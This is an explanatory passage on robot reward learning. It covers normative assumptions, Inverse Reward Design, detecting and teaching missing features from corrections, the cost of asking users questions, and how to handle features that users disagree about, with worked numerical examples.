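Despite these results, designers can still have reason to declare a feature incidental, because a learner cannot start without assumptions and designers have to supply at least some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour fits any reward function if the person's way of planning is unknown. They compare this problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

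Making no assumptions isn't safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a robot does, its regret (the reward it misses) is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. A robot that cannot rule out any reward function therefore always risks that much regret.

There are also practical reasons. Designers choose the sensors and write the first list of features, so they make some decisions about relevance before any user arrives. For many features, one answer suits nearly everybody. It would waste people's time to ask every household whether the robot's elbow angle should affect how it sorts groceries. Users also often misjudge which features matter.

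Somebody has to assume something, but the learner need not treat the assumption as certain. A designer can give cup colour a low starting weight instead of fixing it at zero, and let evidence from the user change it. Armstrong and Mindermann write that staying close to agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a misspecified model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

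The designer still has power under this arrangement, since somebody has to choose the starting weight and how much evidence should change it. But a mistaken starting weight does less harm than a mistaken final one, provided the system can detect the mistake.

### Reading the designer's choices as limited evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She designs her reward function for training maps with only dirt and grass, so it doesn't mention lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it takes her reward function literally.

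Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes

P(designed reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward that the robot earns on the training maps when it follows the designed reward, and β expresses how good Alice is at choosing. If two possible true rewards differ only in how they score lava, V is the same for both, because the training maps contained none. Alice's choice therefore gives the robot no reason to believe that lava is harmless.

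Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a long route takes 10 steps on dirt.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 |
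| Long, on dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst cases instead, so it takes the long one.

In simulation, lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot avoided it reliably when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It also did well without an indicator for lava when the reward depended directly on 50 raw sensor readings. It did much worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target and the designed reward depended on those labels. The robot then had the harder task of finding a weighted sum of the raw readings that reproduced the behaviour planned from the labels. It also had to work out how uncertain to be about the result.

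A learner could interpret augmentation in the same way, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose a designer recolours pictures of empty cups. "Colour never matters" and "colour matters when the cup is full" lead to the same behaviour with empty cups, so the recolouring is no reason to prefer the first. The designer would have to record which situations the recolouring was meant to cover. The learner could then treat both rules as possible and carry a full blue cup slowly.

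A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their model. The robot must also be able to represent something close to the true reward. If it recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts would probably not capture what Alice wants.

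### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot that tracks its uncertainty can still go wrong if every explanation it considers is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods work out which of the available explanations is most likely, without checking whether any of them is right. If the robot has no feature for the bowl, it will attribute a detour around the bowl to something else.

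Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use wasted effort as a warning sign. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the software calculates the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Its confidence in those features is

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

where a is the actual push and a\* is the efficient one. Suppose the robot knows only the cup's height and tilt, and the user pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with a squared force of 9. The push also lowers the cup slightly, which a downward push with a squared force of 1 would have done. The difference is 8, so the confidence is proportional to 0.125. Had the user pushed almost straight down with a squared force of 1.1, the difference would have been 0.1 and the confidence 80 times as high.

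Low confidence suggests that the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for, though they may also have pushed clumsily. High confidence can mislead too. If the easiest way to move the cup away from the laptop also raises it, the robot may conclude that the user wants the cup higher. The check also runs only when the user intervenes, which they can't do if they aren't watching.

When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues' method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, uses feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should be at least as strong at each moment as at every later one, so a trace with 31 moments gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns a feature that fits these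 pairs, and an extra training term makes all the traces start at one common value and end at another.

The software adds the new feature to the reward function with a weight of 0.0, then uses the original push to update the weight. The push that made no sense before can now teach the robot to stay away from the laptop.

When an expert taught a real robot arm, four traces were enough for the method to learn good estimates of distance from the laptop or height above the table. More complicated features needed more traces. When one feature was missing from the reward, the method produced rewards that generalised better than those of a neural network trained on demonstrations.

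Twelve people from a university campus also taught three features each, giving ten traces per feature. Their results were far better than an untrained network's and did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = .0964), although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. All twelve had technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a mouse, which some found frustrating.

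Participants were told which features to teach, so the study did not test whether they could work out what was missing. The robot's raw data consisted only of positions and rotations, so nobody could have taught the robot about the colour of a cup, however many traces they gave.

Moving the arm is also an awkward way to teach some features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method to let people move objects while the robot's motion stays the same. If the person moves only the bowl, the bowl must be the reason for the change, so this variation, unlike a recoloured copy, shows that a feature matters.

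### When a question is worth asking

A robot can also ask before anything goes wrong, but questions take up people's time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a feature matters, ignoring it would cost 10 if it does, and a question costs 0.2 on the same scale. The expected loss from ignoring it is

0.05 × 10 = 0.5

This is more than 0.2, so the robot should ask. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the feature matters is above 2%.

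The calculation assumes that the answer is always right. In the glass mug study, people correctly rejected a harmful change 79% of the time. At that rate, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 × 0.79, or about 0.40, which still justifies the question. The calculation also assumes that the robot will otherwise ignore the feature. If a small detour around the bowl adds a loss of 0.1, the robot should take it without asking.

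Considering features one at a time can lead to too few questions. Suppose forty objects on a table each have a 1% chance of mattering. The expected loss for each is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking about it. But the expected loss for all forty is 4. A broad question such as "Is there anything here I should keep away from?" might carry a penalty of 0.5 and prevent half of that loss, so it would be worth asking.

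The size of the loss should also affect which question the robot asks first. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. A rule like that can give the wrong order for simple questions about whether a feature matters. A feature with a 50% chance of mattering has 1 bit of uncertainty, while one with a 5% chance has 0.29 bits. If the losses from ignoring them when they matter are 0.1 and 10, the expected losses are 0.05 and 0.5, so the robot should ask about the second feature first.

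The probability that a feature matters usually comes from the designer or a language model. If the estimate is 1% when the true chance is 5%, the robot will not ask about the feature, and so will not discover the error. One remedy is for the robot to ask about a few randomly chosen features that seem irrelevant, to check how often the estimates are too low.

The rule fails for features that nobody has listed, because they have no probability to put into it. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that the robot has a set of candidate features. If the set does not include the temperature of the drink, the robot cannot work out that it should ask about temperature. Temperature can still come up if the robot asks a broad question or receives a correction that none of the known features explains. Otherwise, the robot's best protection is to leave things as it finds them and be careful in unfamiliar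 situations.

### A low weight and a deleted feature

A designer who thinks a feature is probably incidental can give it a weight near zero or remove it from the learner's data. The robot may behave the same either way at first, but the learner can use new evidence to revise the feature's weight only if the feature is still in its data.

Suppose the true weight on distance from the bowl is 0.5, and each of the owner's corrections gives an estimate of it with a variance of 1. The table compares learners whose prior for this weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a learner that lacks the feature.

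| Corrections | Starting variance 1 | Starting variance 0.01 | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first two learners both start at zero. The first gets close to the truth after about ten corrections, but the second gets only halfway after a hundred, and few owners would have the patience to give that many. A low weight is therefore a safeguard only if the learner readily changes it in response to corrections. A soft mask with a strong enough penalty can keep a weight at zero whatever the evidence, and so can a prior with no variance.

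This is also why Feature Expansive Reward Learning does no harm by giving a new feature a starting weight of 0.0. The robot can now see the feature, so the next update can raise its weight. In Haug and colleagues' terms, a feature that the learner can see adds nothing to the teaching risk, however small its current weight.

Deleting inputs means a learner needs fewer examples and is less likely to mistake a coincidence for a preference. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) teach robots concepts such as "near" and "upright", and let the robots ask questions like "Does the size of the objects matter?" If the person says no, the software can leave out the size measurements, which speeds up learning.

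Deleting a feature because a person said it doesn't matter is reasonable for a narrow concept whose meaning won't change. It is riskier for a person's preferences, because one careless "no" would remove the information needed to correct it. The system could instead treat the answer as strong evidence that the feature has a low weight. If it has to delete the feature to learn quickly enough, it can keep the original recordings and retrain on them when the person's corrections stop making sense. Retraining can recover the feature only if the recordings captured it, so it can't recover color from black-and-white video.

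Correcting the weight later does not undo harm that has already happened. If the robot breaks a bowl on the first day, its owner can teach it to avoid bowls, but that bowl is still broken. Where a mistake could do permanent damage, the robot needs to ask first or take the detour, even if its reward function would be easy to correct afterwards.

### When users disagree

So far we have considered one user with one true set of weights. In a shared home, one person may want the robot to keep its distance while carrying hot drinks, and another may want it to come close so they can reach the cup. If their weights on distance are +0.6 and −0.6, the average is zero, so a learner that pools their demonstrations will treat distance as incidental, although it matters to both.

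The demonstrator's identity is itself a feature here, and a designer who pools the data deletes it. Recording who gave each demonstration takes little effort and lets the learner estimate separate weights for each person, or at least detect a large spread behind an average of zero. It also makes the check for missing features more reliable, because a robot designed for one set of preferences may treat a second person's push as evidence that its feature list is incomplete.

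Giving each person separate weights resolves a disagreement when the robot serves one person at a time, but not when people share the outcome, as when only one of them minds coffee near the bowl. One approach is to compare what each person stands to lose. If ignoring the bowl means an expected loss of 0.5 for its owner and a detour means a loss of 0.1 for the other person, the robot should take the detour. But this comparison puts both people's losses on one scale, and choosing the scale is another normative assumption. Some disagreements need a rule instead of a sum of losses, such as those in which somebody has a right to equal treatment whatever the user wants.

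People's own judgments are also inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and surveys in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values. They also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A user's answer is therefore better evidence than a designer's guess about that user, but it can still be wrong or go out of date. The robot should keep the feature in its data after the user says it doesn't matter, and let the user change that answer later.
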